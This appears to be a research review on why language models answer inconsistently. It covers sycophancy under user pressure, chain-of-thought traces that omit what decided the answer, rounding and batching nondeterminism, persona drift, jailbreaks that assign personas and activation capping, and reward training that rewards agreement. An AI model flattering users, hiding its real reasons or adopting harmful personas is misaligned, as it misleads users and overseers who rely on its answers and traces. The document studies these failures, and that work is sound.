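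The reasoning changed most on yes-or-no questions about pathology images. Claude Sonnet 4.6's reasoning was sycophantic in 76.4% of cases when the user's claim came with the question, and in 95.7% when the claim came after the model had answered correctly. Grok 4.2's rate, averaged over all four types of question, was lower when the claim came after a correct answer (10.9%) than when it came with the question (37.1%).

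The results differ from those of Li and colleagues partly because the two studies measure different things. Their 50% is a share of flips, while the 1.39 points are a difference between rates over all responses. This doesn't explain the whole contrast, because 1.39 points is small even compared with the rate of sycophantic answers the image models gave in single-message cases, which was about 39%.

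The scoring also differed. Li and colleagues' reader saw only the trace, but the judges in the image study saw the trace and the answer together and labelled both. An obviously sycophantic answer may have made them more likely to see sycophancy in the reasoning. Human annotators agreed well with the judges' labels, but this agreement wouldn't reveal the bias if the annotators had also read both parts together.

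Where the reasoning appears may also matter, since Gemma's low rate suggests that a mismatch is less likely when the reasoning is part of the reply. In the image study, GPT-5.4 Mini and Gemini 3 Flash ran in their standard mode. But Claude Sonnet 4.6 had extended thinking on and Grok 4.2 had high reasoning effort, and their reasoning and answers still usually changed together.

The most useful evidence comes from an experiment on cases where the model had given way to all five kinds of pressure. The image researchers replaced the sycophantic reasoning with the model's own correct reasoning from before the pressure, left the user's wrong claim in place, and let the model write only a new answer. On mathematics problems with diagrams, 79.2% of the new answers were correct, compared with 31.4% on pathology questions.

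On most of the pathology questions, the model had correct reasoning available and still gave a wrong answer, the same pattern Li and colleagues found. Both studies also found the closest link between reasoning and answer in mathematics, where the last step of the calculation is usually the answer, so the kind of task probably explains part of the difference between them. The 79.2% doesn't show that the model followed every step, because the restored reasoning may have stated the answer and the model could have copied it.

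### Producing an answer and judging it

Developers often have a model check its own work, which assumes that it applies the same standards when checking as when writing. Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026), in *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, tested this assumption on ten models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, using 491 concepts such as Bayes' rule and myocardial infarction.

In each test, the model produced something with a stated property and then judged whether it had that property. For example, it rewrote a multiple-choice question so that "none of the above" became correct, then answered the new question. In other tests, it wrote a deliberately flawed explanation or listed attributes that fit an example. Gemini 2.5 described the six-yard line on a football pitch, listed its attributes, and then judged that the line lacked at least one of them.

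Mancoridis and Hitzig corrected the agreement rates for chance, because guessing succeeds more often on some tests than on others. They used the same formula as Cohen's kappa, so a model that agrees with itself on 75% of yes-or-no tests scores 0.5. On the "none of the above" test, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.71 and GPT-5.2 scored 0.13, with standard errors of about 0.15. Random variation is probably not the main reason for such gaps, since on average 92.3% of repeated runs matched the majority result.

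Mancoridis and Hitzig then compared these scores with how often the models repeated clinical mistakes that doctors had confirmed. Models with higher consistency scores repeated more of the mistakes, even after adjusting for performance on medical exam questions. The coefficient was 1.116, so a consistency score 0.2 higher is associated with about 1.25 times the odds of repeating a mistake. If one model repeats 20% of the mistakes, a model scoring 0.2 higher would be expected to repeat about 24%.

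This does not show that consistency causes mistakes. The 440 data points come from only ten models, and the relationship appears when those models are compared with each other. Within a single model, the concepts it applied more consistently did not clearly have more mistakes (the coefficient fell to 0.147, with a standard error of 0.334). Some other difference between the models, such as a tendency to say yes, could therefore explain the result. Mancoridis and Hitzig could not fully separate that tendency from consistency. The catalogue of mistakes may also resemble some models' errors more than others'.

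The relationship also became much weaker without one of the 12 tests, in which the model writes a correct answer with incomplete reasoning and then judges it. A model that endorses incomplete reasoning may well leave safety warnings out of medical advice, so this test could be measuring a specific weakness instead of general consistency.

The finding still matters for self-checking, because a model that approves its own mistake adds no protection. Asking the question again doesn't help with errors like those of the invented model Cedar, which *Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues) calls self-consistent errors.

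Some tests of this kind may also require consistency that logic doesn't. *Flip It and Reverse It* (Smith, 2026) reordered the options in everyday decisions and swapped each premise with the conclusion the model had chosen. Four models were fully consistent in only 46% to 66% of cases. But a valid inference may not hold after the swap. Rain is a good reason to carry an umbrella, but seeing someone with an umbrella doesn't establish that it is raining, because they may only be expecting rain.

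### Does the trace show how the model reached its answer?

A trace is text the model generates, and it may leave out whatever determined the answer. Researchers call a trace faithful if it reflects the process that produced the answer. They can test this by planting a cue, such as a remark that the user favours option B. If the model switches to B but its trace never mentions the remark, the trace has omitted a cause. *Talked Out of the Truth* cites a 2025 paper by Chen, Benton and colleagues, which found that reasoning models often don't mention such cues, and that cues about the user's opinion are among those they report least faithfully.

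Another test is to shorten, reword or corrupt the trace and see whether the answer changes. The image study included a test of this type, which restored the correct reasoning, and the results suggest that a trace's influence depends on the task and the model. On the mathematics problems, Gemini 3 Flash and Grok 4.2 corrected almost all of their answers, while GPT-5.4 Mini corrected only half.

A model that reasons the same way each time may also be giving a stock response. *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (2026) scored models' explanations of six moral dilemmas by stage of moral development, using a scale from psychology. The average scores ranged only from 5.28 for a dilemma about stolen food to 5.61 for the trolley problem. The paper concludes that the models weren't adapting their reasoning to the problem. That goes too far, because two quite different arguments can belong to the same stage. But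 the result shows why tests of reasoning, like tests of answers, should include changes to the problem that ought to affect the response.

A stable trace shows that a model reliably gives the same justification. This is useful to a hospital that has to record reasons for its decisions, since a reviewer who finds a flaw in the justification can expect the same flaw in other cases. A separate test is needed to find out whether the justification guides the answer. One simple test, using the epilepsy example, is to take a model that always writes trace A and ask it about the patient who has sold his car. If the model still recommends reporting him, danger to other people can't have been the deciding reason. A change to keeping quiet would be some evidence that the danger affected the first answer, even if the trace leaves out other influences.

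## Why does the same model behave differently in different contexts?

To find out why a model's answer changes, researchers vary one factor and keep everything else fixed. The causes they have found include the order in which a chip adds numbers, the character the model presents, and the company's choice of which model to run.

*The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) separates the random choice of tokens from other sources of variation, such as the servers, the assembled context or a live database. The airline agent that approved some refund requests and denied identical ones may have drawn different tokens, or a database it consulted may have changed between requests. A fixed seed can reproduce the random draws, but the database could still change.

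### Chance

At temperature zero, the software always takes the most probable token, so any remaining variation must have another source. Testers can't always use this check. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026), a test of models on a graduate economics exam, notes that OpenAI's programming interface rejects requests that set a temperature for its reasoning models.

Outputs vary even where testers can set the temperature to zero. In *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026), identical prompts at this setting produced distinct outputs in about 24% of runs for GPT-4o mini and 9% for Llama 3.1 8B. These figures count any difference in the text, so many of the outputs may have meant the same thing.

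The remaining variation comes from rounding, which can make a total depend on the order in which numbers are added. Many servers store numbers in a format called BF16, which just above 1 can only represent numbers in steps of 1/128, or about 0.0078. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1. If the computer adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.0043, which is more than half a step, so the total rounds up to 1.0078. If it adds 0.0016 to 1 first, the result rounds back to 1, and it rounds back to 1 again after the computer adds 0.0027.

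The order can change because a server processes several users' requests together, in a batch, and may split up its sums differently for batches of different sizes. In a post on *Connectionism*, the research blog of the AI company Thinking Machines, Horace He and colleagues attribute the variation mainly to changes in server load, which change the batch size (quoted on a programmer's blog, Willison 2025). The best evidence for this explanation is that Qwen3 8B gave identical outputs after the company replaced the relevant operations with versions that calculate the same way for any batch size. One user's request can therefore affect another user's answer without entering the context.

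Yuan and colleagues measured how much rounding can change a model's answers. They ran four small models at temperature zero on 12 combinations of chip type, number of chips and batch size. For one reasoning model, a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek R1, the text diverged across these combinations on over 90% of the problems in a mathematics benchmark. With FP32, a more precise number format, it diverged on 2.2%.

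In one example, the model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91% on one configuration. On another, it gave "have" 46.65% and "know" 46.64%. Reasoning models are especially likely to diverge because their top two tokens are often this close and they write so many tokens. If each token had a 1 in 10,000 chance of changing, a 300-token answer would diverge about 3% of the time and a 10,000-token one about 63% of the time.

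Outputs can diverge in their text and still reach the same answer. The DeepSeek model's accuracy on that mathematics benchmark had a standard deviation of only 1.04 percentage points across the 12 configurations. The standard deviation was 9.15 points on AIME 2024, a harder mathematics competition, but that test has only 30 problems, so 9.15 points amounts to fewer than three problems.

*Beyond Reproducibility* (Fu, Martínez and colleagues, 2026) examined token probabilities in four models with 8 to 12 billion parameters. Changing the other requests in the batch noticeably moved probabilities between 0.1 and 0.9 but hardly moved those near 0 or 1. Rounding therefore matters most where the model was already close to choosing a different token.

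### How one word can redirect an answer

Changing a token is harmless if the sentence still means the same thing. In *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024) looked for tokens that change the final answer. At each token in a GPT-3.5 reply, they substituted other tokens the model might plausibly have produced, let it finish the reply many times from each one, and counted how often each final answer came up.

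In one paper's introductory example, a model is asked who the British head of state is. If its reasoning begins by giving the year as 2021, it names Queen Elizabeth, but if it gives the year as 2024, it names King Charles. In one of the paper's tests, the model was most likely to give the correct answer, the actress Robin Tunney, until a single token early in its reply. After that token, nearly every continuation named Mia Sara. Some of these shifts occurred at words such as "that" or "who", or even at punctuation marks.

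This method isolates the effect of a token well, because the question and all the earlier text stay the same. It also shows why a model's confidence in its final word can be misleading. Once the model has written that the year is 2021, it may be almost certain to name Queen Elizabeth, even if it was nearly as likely to write a different year.

The choice of a single token can also affect the answer in models smaller and newer than GPT-3.5. *The Direction of Ignorance* (2026) shows three arithmetic problems on which Llama 3.2 3B left out a quantity after choosing a common token. In one, the model wrote a comma after "There are 4 friends" and forgot to count the birthday host. When the researchers weakened an internal signal that favours common tokens, the model wrote "invited" instead of the comma and got the right answer. The paper presents these examples as illustrative, and weakening the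 signal also affected the rest of the reply, so the change of token may not fully explain the correct answer.

### Wording and layout

A model processes its context through a series of layers, each of which revises the model's internal numbers, called activations. If two layouts of the same question produce different activations, the answers can differ too.

Kang, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *When Format Changes Meaning*, traced this through Llama 3.1 8B. They gave each question eight layouts by adding or removing two spaces and by writing labels such as "Question" normally or in capitals. They kept the wording of the question the same, and the software always chose the most probable token.

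The more ways two layouts differed, the further apart their activations were, with correlations of 0.64 to 0.92 in the most predictive layer. Answers agreed less when the activations were further apart, with correlations of −0.31 to −0.64. This second correlation was strongest in the middle of the network, typically between layers 10 and 18 of 32.

Kang and colleagues conclude that the model is inconsistent because it fails to separate form from meaning. The correlations fit that explanation but don't establish it. The number of differences between two layouts predicted disagreement about as well, with correlations of −0.40 to −0.60 in 12 of 17 cases, so the distance between activations might only reflect how much the layout changed. To show that the middle layers are responsible, researchers would have to alter the activations there and check whether the answers agreed again.

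People do much better on this test. Of three graduate-level participants, two gave the same answers in nearly all eight layouts. The third changed answers on 16.3% of questions when the layout changed and 23.8% when it stayed the same, so the cause was probably inattention.

No single change to spacing or capitalization was consistently the worst. Llama's confidence was a better guide to its consistency, which tended to be higher on questions where it gave its answer a high probability. This fits the finding about rounding. If two options are nearly tied, a stray space may be enough to change which one is ahead.

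Feldhus, Baeumel and colleagues (2026), in *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge*, did intervene inside the network. They wanted to know why a model judges the same text differently when it has to give a rating from 1 to 5 instead of a yes or no. In one example, Gemma 3 12B rated the similarity of two descriptions of a boy jumping into a lake at 3 out of 5, but answered "No" when asked whether they were similar. (These answers may not conflict, since a 3 is also a lukewarm verdict.)

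The researchers made pairs of prompts that deserved different ratings and estimated how much each connection inside the model contributed to the difference in the expected rating,

$$\text{EV} = \sum_r r \cdot P(r)$$

where $P(r)$ is the probability of rating $r$. A model that gives 40% to a 3 and 60% to a 4 has an expected rating of 3.6. The most important connections form what researchers call a circuit. Feldhus and colleagues traced one circuit for ratings and another for yes-or-no answers or similar labels. They call the part common to both the "Latent Evaluator" and the parts specific to each format "Task Formatters".

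Disabling the shared part destroyed the models' ability to judge. In four of the five models, it generally did less damage to factual knowledge than disabling an equally large random set of components, which suggests that the shared part is fairly specialised.

In the most direct test, the researchers recorded the activations of the shared part while a model processed a rating prompt whose answer should be 5 out of 5. They then copied these activations into the same model while it processed a yes-or-no prompt whose answer should be negative. If the shared part carries the judgment, the answer should flip to positive. The table gives the percentage of answers that flipped.

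| Model | Grammar | Logical inference | Similarity | Customer reviews | Comparing replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 100.0 | 99.1 | 100.0 | 66.4 | 100.0 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 91.7 | 4.0 | 5.1 | 31.2 | 41.2 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 14.9 | 3.7 | 50.0 | 0.0 | 7.7 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.0 | 0.7 | 96.8 | 1.1 | 5.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 25.0 | 4.2 | no result | 0.0 | 22.2 |

The result for Qwen 2.5 7B is strong evidence that this model forms one judgment and then converts it into whichever format the prompt requests. In the other four models, the transplant flipped more than half of the answers in only two of 19 tests. Feldhus and colleagues think the formatting parts fail to pass on the transplanted judgment, and they support this with experiments that moved the output by changing a single direction in the activations. But they acknowledge that the shared part itself could also work differently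 in each format, so the word "Explain" in the title is premature for those four models.

### Persona

A model can present many characters besides its default assistant. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) measured how close Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B each were to their default character at a given moment.

The researchers began with 275 roles, such as editor, jester and ghost. For each role, they wrote five system prompts and combined them with 240 questions to get 1,200 replies. Another model checked whether each reply expressed the role. They averaged the activations over the replies that did to get one vector, or list of numbers, per role, and did the same for replies in the default character.

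When they analysed how the role vectors differ, the largest source of variation in all three models ran from fantastical characters such as bards and ghosts to roles such as consultant and reviewer. The default assistant lay close to the consultant end. They then defined the Assistant Axis directly as

$$v = \bar h_{\text{assistant}} - \bar h_{\text{roles}}$$

where $\bar h_{\text{assistant}}$ is the average for the default character and $\bar h_{\text{roles}}$ is the average over the roles that the model fully adopted. How far a reply's activations point along $v$ shows how assistant-like the model is at that moment.

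To test whether a direction found this way influences the assistant character or only accompanies it, the researchers pushed the models' activations along it. Pushing away from the assistant end made models more likely to give themselves human names and life stories. Qwen, pushed this way and told to act as an economist, said it had been born in São Paulo. Pushing toward the assistant end reduced harmful replies to jailbreaks that assign the model a persona. Without a push, those jailbreaks succeeded 65% to 89% of the time.

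Even before post-training, pushing a base model toward the assistant end of the axis made it describe itself more often as a helpful person, such as a therapist or consultant. Post-training therefore seems to build on characters the model has already learned from human writing.

Lu and colleagues tested models in 100 conversations on each of four subjects, with other models playing the users for up to 15 turns per conversation. The tested models stayed near the assistant end when they helped with code or writing, but moved away from it in conversations that resembled therapy and in philosophical discussions about AI. Emotional disclosures and messages that pressed a model to describe its inner experience moved it away from the assistant end, while practical questions kept it close.

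The researchers call this persona drift, but the change depended heavily on the latest message and was not simply a gradual slide. That message's content explained 53% to 77% of the variation in where the next reply fell on the axis, but only about 10% of the variation in how far the model had moved since its previous reply. In one conversation, a jailbreak made Qwen act as a broker of inside information and give unethical advice. After several ordinary requests for explanations, Qwen returned to the assistant range, and it then refused to help obtain a fake passport in half of the reruns.

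Moving away from the assistant end makes harmful replies more likely but doesn't guarantee them. Distance from that end had a correlation of 0.39 to 0.52 with the rate of harmful replies on the next turn, so it explained roughly 15% to 27% of the variation. The "angel" and "demon" personas lie about equally far from the assistant, but the demon gave more harmful replies.

Finally, Lu and colleagues limited how far the activations could move, which they call activation capping:

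$$h \leftarrow h - v \cdot \min(\langle h, v\rangle - \tau,\ 0)$$

Here $h$ is the activation, $\langle h, v\rangle$ is its position along the axis given by the unit vector $v$, and $\tau$ is the lowest position allowed. If $\tau$ is 5 and the position is 3, the formula adds 2 along the axis to bring the position up to 5. If the position is 8, nothing changes.

Capping several layers of Qwen and Llama reduced harmful replies to persona jailbreaks by nearly 60% without noticeably lowering scores for following instructions, knowledge, mathematics or emotional intelligence. A model that had complied with 80% of the jailbreaks would still comply with about 32%. The researchers chose the best of many settings using these same tests, so the results may be somewhat worse on new tests. None of the four benchmarks covers fiction or role-play, where a cap seems most likely to do damage.

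The researchers also replayed individual conversations with the user's messages unchanged. In one, a simulated user came to believe that Qwen was awakening and mentioned that relatives were worried. The original model encouraged the belief, while the capped model was more cautious. Because the cap was the only planned difference, this is good evidence that the persona contributed to the behaviour, at least in these models. None of the models tested is a frontier model, and Qwen's thinking mode was off. The axis can't explain every effect of a long context, since a model's political answers may shift after it reads a book even if it remains an ordinary assistant.

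### Training that rewards agreement

Judges in the Meta study that were consistent across reruns could still change their verdicts when someone objected. Near-ties and personas don't fully explain this. One likely reason is that post-training often relies on human ratings, and people tend to like being agreed with.

In a common method, people compare pairs of answers, and developers train a second model to give each answer a score, called a reward, that predicts which one people will choose. The usual formula is

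$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}$$

where $r_A$ and $r_B$ are the rewards. Suppose two answers are equally good except that A agrees with the user, and people choose A 60% of the time. The difference in reward is then $\ln(0.6/0.4)$, or about 0.41.

The developers next train the assistant to earn high rewards, with a penalty for moving too far from its original behaviour. In the ideal case, this gives

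$$\frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(A)}{\pi_{\text{new}}(B)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{old}}(A)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(B)} \cdot e^{(r_A-r_B)/\beta}$$

where $\pi$ is the probability that the assistant gives an answer and $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty. If the assistant gave A and B equally often before and $\beta$ is 0.1, it now gives A about 98% of the time. A mild preference among the raters has become a nearly fixed habit in the model. Raters who could tell that B was more accurate might have reversed the result, so the risk is greatest on questions they can't check.

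The original evidence for this preference among raters comes from Mrinank Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic, who analysed a set of human comparisons in 2023 and found that agreement with the user's views was one of the best predictors of which answer people preferred. But they also found sycophancy in a model before this stage of training began, so human ratings can't be the only cause. Myra Cheng and colleagues (2025) found that people who discussed personal conflicts with a model rated sycophantic replies as higher in quality and were more willing to use the sycophantic model again.

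A product failure also suggests that rewarding user approval can make a model more sycophantic. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, and users complained that it had become absurdly flattering. OpenAI withdrew the update within days. The company said it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this and other changes had probably weakened the reward that kept sycophancy in check. Because the update changed several things at once, we can't isolate the effect of the ratings. A cleaner test would be to train two copies of a model that differ only in that reward.

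### Changes to the product

The GPT-4o update is also a documented case of a model's behaviour changing while its name stayed the same. Someone who asked ChatGPT to assess a business plan before and after the update could get very different answers. OpenAI first tried to reduce the updated model's flattery by editing the system prompt, then restored the earlier version, so users encountered at least three variants within a few days. Changes to Grok's system prompts had a similar effect.

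Routing can also make what appears to be one model behave differently. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, ChatGPT used an automatic switch to choose between a fast model and a slower reasoning one. The switch failed for part of the first day, and Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, said this had made GPT-5 seem "way dumber".

Anthropic described a less visible case in a report on faults from the same month. Some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 went to servers set up for much longer contexts, which made the replies worse. The fault affected 0.8% of requests at first and 16% in the worst hour. Follow-up requests tended to go to the same kind of server, so a user who asked again could easily get another bad reply, while a colleague trying the same prompt might see nothing wrong.

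### What a rerun can detect

A rerun repeats the prompt, so it reveals only causes that vary while the prompt stays the same.

| Cause | Does an immediate rerun reveal it? | A better test |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling | Yes | Fix the seed or set the temperature to zero, where possible |
| Rounding and server load | Yes, if the load changes | Keep the batch size fixed or calculate with more precision |
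| Wording and layout | No | Change only the form and subtract the noise floor |
| Persona | No | Ask the same question in a new conversation, or cap the activations |
| Rewards for agreement | No | Reverse the user's stated view, or compare versions trained with different rewards |
| Version, system prompt or routing | Rarely | Send fixed prompts on a schedule and from several accounts |

Hydari and Iqbal recommend saving the whole context, including retrieved documents, memory and the list of available tools, so that a run can be repeated exactly. An agent's developer would also have to replay each tool's recorded output, because a live search may return different results.

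A few reruns can't show whether a strange answer came from chance or from a changed product. An answer that the model gives 20% of the time has about an 11% chance of not appearing in ten reruns. Fifty reruns would reduce that chance to about 1 in 70,000. If the answer still didn't appear, the developer would have good reason to suspect a cause other than sampling.

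## Can consistency be separated from general intelligence?

Consistency and ability seem to be separate properties, though not completely. Sampling, layout and persona can all change a model's answer without changing what the model is able to do. But a model that never makes a mistake must be consistent on questions with one right answer. How separate the two properties can be depends on what "ability" means and on how researchers score consistency.

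### One factor behind most benchmark scores

Models that do well on one benchmark usually do well on others. The research organisation Epoch AI compared pairs of benchmarks, including tests of mathematics, coding and reasoning, and found a median rank correlation of 0.73. When researchers refer to a model's general intelligence or general capability, they usually mean whatever produces this pattern.

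They estimate it with factor analysis, which psychologists also use on human test scores. If there is only one factor, the method describes each score as

$$z_{ij} = \lambda_j g_i + e_{ij}$$

Here $z_{ij}$ is model $i$'s score on benchmark $j$, in standard deviations from the average. The model's position on the general factor is $g_i$, the benchmark's loading on that factor is $\lambda_j$, and $e_{ij}$ is the part of the score the factor doesn't explain. If a benchmark has a loading of 0.8, a model two standard deviations above average on the factor should score about 1.6 standard deviations above average on the benchmark. The square of the loading, 0.64, is the share of the variance in the benchmark's scores that the factor explains.

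*A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) applied factor analysis to 156 models and 10 widely used benchmarks. One factor accounted for 75% of the variance. Every benchmark had a loading above 0.76 on this factor, so it explains at least 58% of the variance in each.

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* used a related method, principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of scores that captures the most variance. The first component captured about half of it. The second separated models that were good at agentic tasks but relatively weak at vision and advanced mathematics from models with the opposite profile. The five models that scored highest on the second component were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, hence the title. This component was barely larger than one that random data would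 produce. Epoch AI also filled in missing scores using those of similar models, which may have made the benchmarks look more alike than they are.

The general factor may partly reflect model size. In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2025) analysed 19 reasoning tasks and found a dominant factor that explained 72% of the variance the tasks shared. Adjusting for the models' number of parameters reduced the average correlation between tasks from 0.64 to 0.48. Kearns calls the factor a proxy for size, although size explained only about half of its variance. How dominant the factor looks also depends partly on the scale used, because it split into several smaller factors when Kearns rescaled the scores, even without adding size to the analysis.

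Epoch AI's article offers two explanations for the general factor. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on very different tasks. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, and scores rise together because developers work on all of them at once. Both worlds would produce nearly the same table of scores, but in a contingent world, consistency would rise with the other scores only if developers worked on it too.

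None of these analyses shows whether consistency belongs to the general factor, because the benchmarks hardly measure consistency. The invented models Ash and Birch, which have the same average accuracy, would get the same score on the factor.

Haznitrama and colleagues did see such differences in another test, in which a model searches for tokens hidden in a picture of boxes and loses points for avoidable mistakes such as reopening an empty box. Over three identical runs of the easy version, Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 0.41 on a scale from 0 to 1, with a standard deviation of 0.38. Scores of 0.03, 0.41 and 0.79 would give that result. Haznitrama and colleagues attribute this to inconsistency rather than a lack of capability, but an average of 0.41 on an easy task suggests both.

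### Correlating a new measure with capability

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, designed a test that can be adapted to consistency. They worried that a company could train a larger model and present its higher score on a safety benchmark as progress on safety. To check whether a safety benchmark allows this, they ran a set of models on standard capability benchmarks and used each model's score on the first principal component of the results as its capability score. They then calculated the rank correlation between the models' capability scores and their safety scores, where a higher safety score means safer behaviour.

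A correlation below 0.40 counted as low. For comparison, the capability benchmarks had an average correlation of about 0.68 with each other. The table gives some of the results for chat models.

| Benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognises everyday moral considerations | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Gives replies that a model judge rates highly | 0.79 |
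| GPQA | Answers very hard science questions | 0.78 |
| Discrim-Eval | Treats demographic groups alike in decisions | 0.33 |
| MACHIAVELLI | Behaves ethically in text adventure games | −0.50 |
| Sycophancy | Doesn't repeat the answer the user prefers | −0.67 |

These models, which include Llama 3 and Mixtral, date from 2024 or earlier, so the correlations may differ for current models. The table includes GPQA because researchers had used it to study how people might supervise models that know more than they do.

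The sycophancy result means that the more capable models in this group tended to be more sycophantic. Ren and colleagues count it as a low correlation because a company couldn't improve such a score just by making a model more capable. But a correlation of −0.67 is about as strong as the typical correlation between two capability benchmarks, so capability predicted sycophancy fairly well. Only a correlation near zero would suggest that the two were unrelated, and even that wouldn't show that a benchmark was any good, since random scores would also have a correlation near zero with capability.

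The formula used to measure a property can determine how strongly it correlates with accuracy. Ren and colleagues measured calibration, which is how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy, in two ways on the same questions. Across chat models, the root mean squared calibration error correlated with accuracy at only 0.20, while the Brier score correlated at 0.96.

In its simplest form, the Brier score is the average squared difference between a model's confidence and the outcome, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A model that is right with probability $a$ and always states $a$ as its confidence is perfectly calibrated, but its Brier score is $a(1-a)$, which is 0.25 at 50% accuracy and 0.0475 at 95%. Lower is better, so the more accurate model gets a better score even though both are perfectly calibrated. Rabanser and colleagues present reliability as a property separate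 from capability, but one of the three parts of their overall reliability score is a Brier score, so the overall score partly depends on accuracy.

To apply the test to consistency, researchers would run models repeatedly on the same tasks, give each model a consistency score and correlate the scores with capability. They would need many models, because with 15, the number that Rabanser and colleagues tested, a measured correlation of 0.40 would be compatible with true values from about −0.14 to 0.76. The models should also have been released within a fairly short period, because Epoch AI warns that mixing old and new models tends to raise the correlation between any two benchmarks. Researchers would also have to check whether their consistency score partly measures accuracy, as the Brier score does.

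### How accuracy limits outcome consistency

Outcome consistency does have accuracy built in. It is the average over tasks of $(2p-1)^2$, where $p$ is a task's success rate. If the model's average accuracy is $a$, then the average of $2p-1$ is $2a-1$, and splitting the average square into a squared mean and a variance gives

$$C_{\text{out}} = (2a-1)^2 + 4\,\text{Var}(p) \;\ge\; (2a-1)^2$$

where $\text{Var}(p)$ is the variance of the success rates across tasks. A variance can't be negative, so outcome consistency can't fall below $(2a-1)^2$. The last column of the table puts the same limit in more familiar terms.

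| Average accuracy | Lowest possible outcome consistency | Highest possible chance that one run of a task succeeds and another fails |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 50% |
| 60% | 0.04 | 48% |
| 80% | 0.36 | 32% |
| 90% | 0.64 | 18% |
| 95% | 0.81 | 9.5% |
| 99% | 0.96 | 2% |

A model can have an outcome consistency of 1 at any accuracy by always succeeding on some tasks and always failing on the rest. Ash, which is 80% accurate, does this and scores 1. Birch is also 80% accurate but succeeds four times in five on every task, so it scores 0.36, the lowest possible score at that accuracy. Models with 50% accuracy can score anywhere from 0 to 1, while models with 95% accuracy must score between 0.81 and 1.

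The limit is symmetrical around 50% accuracy, so a model with 5% accuracy also scores at least 0.81. The lowest possible score falls to 0 as accuracy rises from 5% to 50%, and then rises again. Consistency could therefore correlate positively with capability among strong models and negatively among weak ones for purely arithmetical reasons. One precaution is to choose tasks on which the models' accuracy is between 30% and 70%, where the lowest possible score is at most 0.16.

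Another is to measure how much of the available range a model uses:

$$\frac{C_{\text{out}} - (2a-1)^2}{1-(2a-1)^2} = \frac{\text{Var}(p)}{a(1-a)}$$

Ash scores 1 on this measure and Birch scores 0. The measure is the same as Cohen's kappa for the agreement between two runs. But a benchmark that mixes very easy and very hard tasks gives every model a high score, so scores are only comparable between models tested on the same benchmark. The result also depends on a handful of failures when accuracy is close to 100%.

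The limit applies only to whether repeated runs of the same tasks succeed. A model with 95% accuracy can still take its steps in a different order every time, or change its verdict on a moral dilemma that has no agreed answer. It can also give a consistent answer across reruns but change it when a user objects, as some of the judges in the Meta study did.

### Agents that repeat themselves

A consistent model need not be accurate, even if a very accurate model has to be consistent. In *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, Mehta (2026) tested how often consistency and accuracy occur together. Four models each answered 200 questions ten times, for a total of 8,000 runs. The questions required combining facts from several documents, which the models could search for and read. Mehta counted the distinct action sequences each model used on each question, then compared accuracy on questions with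 at most two sequences to accuracy on questions with at least four.

| Model | At most 2 sequences | At least 4 sequences | Gap (points) | Gap on easy questions (points) | Partial correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 86.5% | 41.2% | 45.3 | 16.5 | −0.49 |
| GPT-5 | 85.9% | 53.1% | 32.8 | 6.8 | −0.16 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 86.4% | 60.3% | 26.1 | −0.5 | 0.01 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 82.3% | 64.7% | 17.6 | 11.2 | −0.16 |

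Every model was right more often when its runs were similar. This may be because hard questions cause both mistakes and inconsistent searches. The last column gives the correlation between the number of sequences and accuracy after adjusting for difficulty, where a negative value means more sequences went with lower accuracy. The relationship remained statistically significant for three of the four models, but the number of sequences explained less than 3% of the remaining variance for GPT-5 and Llama, compared with about 24% for Gemini.

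The adjustment may be too strong. Mehta measured difficulty by the average accuracy of all four models, including the one under study, so the adjustment could remove some of the difference that comes from that model rather than from the question. On the other hand, each step is another chance to diverge, so questions that took more steps also tended to produce more sequences, and the number of sequences is partly a measure of length.

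This relationship holds across questions within one model, so it doesn't show that more capable models are more consistent. Comparing the models gives only weak evidence. Llama was slightly more accurate than Gemini (73.7% compared with 72.2%) but used more sequences per question (4.2 compared with 3.2). Mehta had to change a sampling setting to make Gemini vary at all, so the comparison depends partly on that setting.

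A smaller experiment in the same study separates the two properties more directly. Mehta ran 20 of the questions five times at different temperatures. Raising the temperature from 0 to 0.7 increased Gemini's average number of sequences from 1.0 to 2.2 and Claude's from 1.0 to 1.7, while Gemini's accuracy stayed at 75% and Claude's at 85%. Consistency therefore changed with the same weights and no measured change in accuracy. However, 20 questions are too few to rule out a modest change in accuracy, and an older model, GPT-4o, was nine percentage points more accurate at temperature zero.

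The models also differed in whether they repeated their mistakes. On 61% of the questions that Claude got wrong by majority, its runs followed at most two different sequences of actions, compared with 25% for Llama. This limits the use of disagreement between runs as a warning sign. When Mehta kept only the questions on which three runs gave the same answer, accuracy rose to 87% or 88% for every model except Gemini, but this left out 38% to 46% of the questions. A majority vote of three runs, which answers every question, raised accuracy by at most two percentage points for any model.

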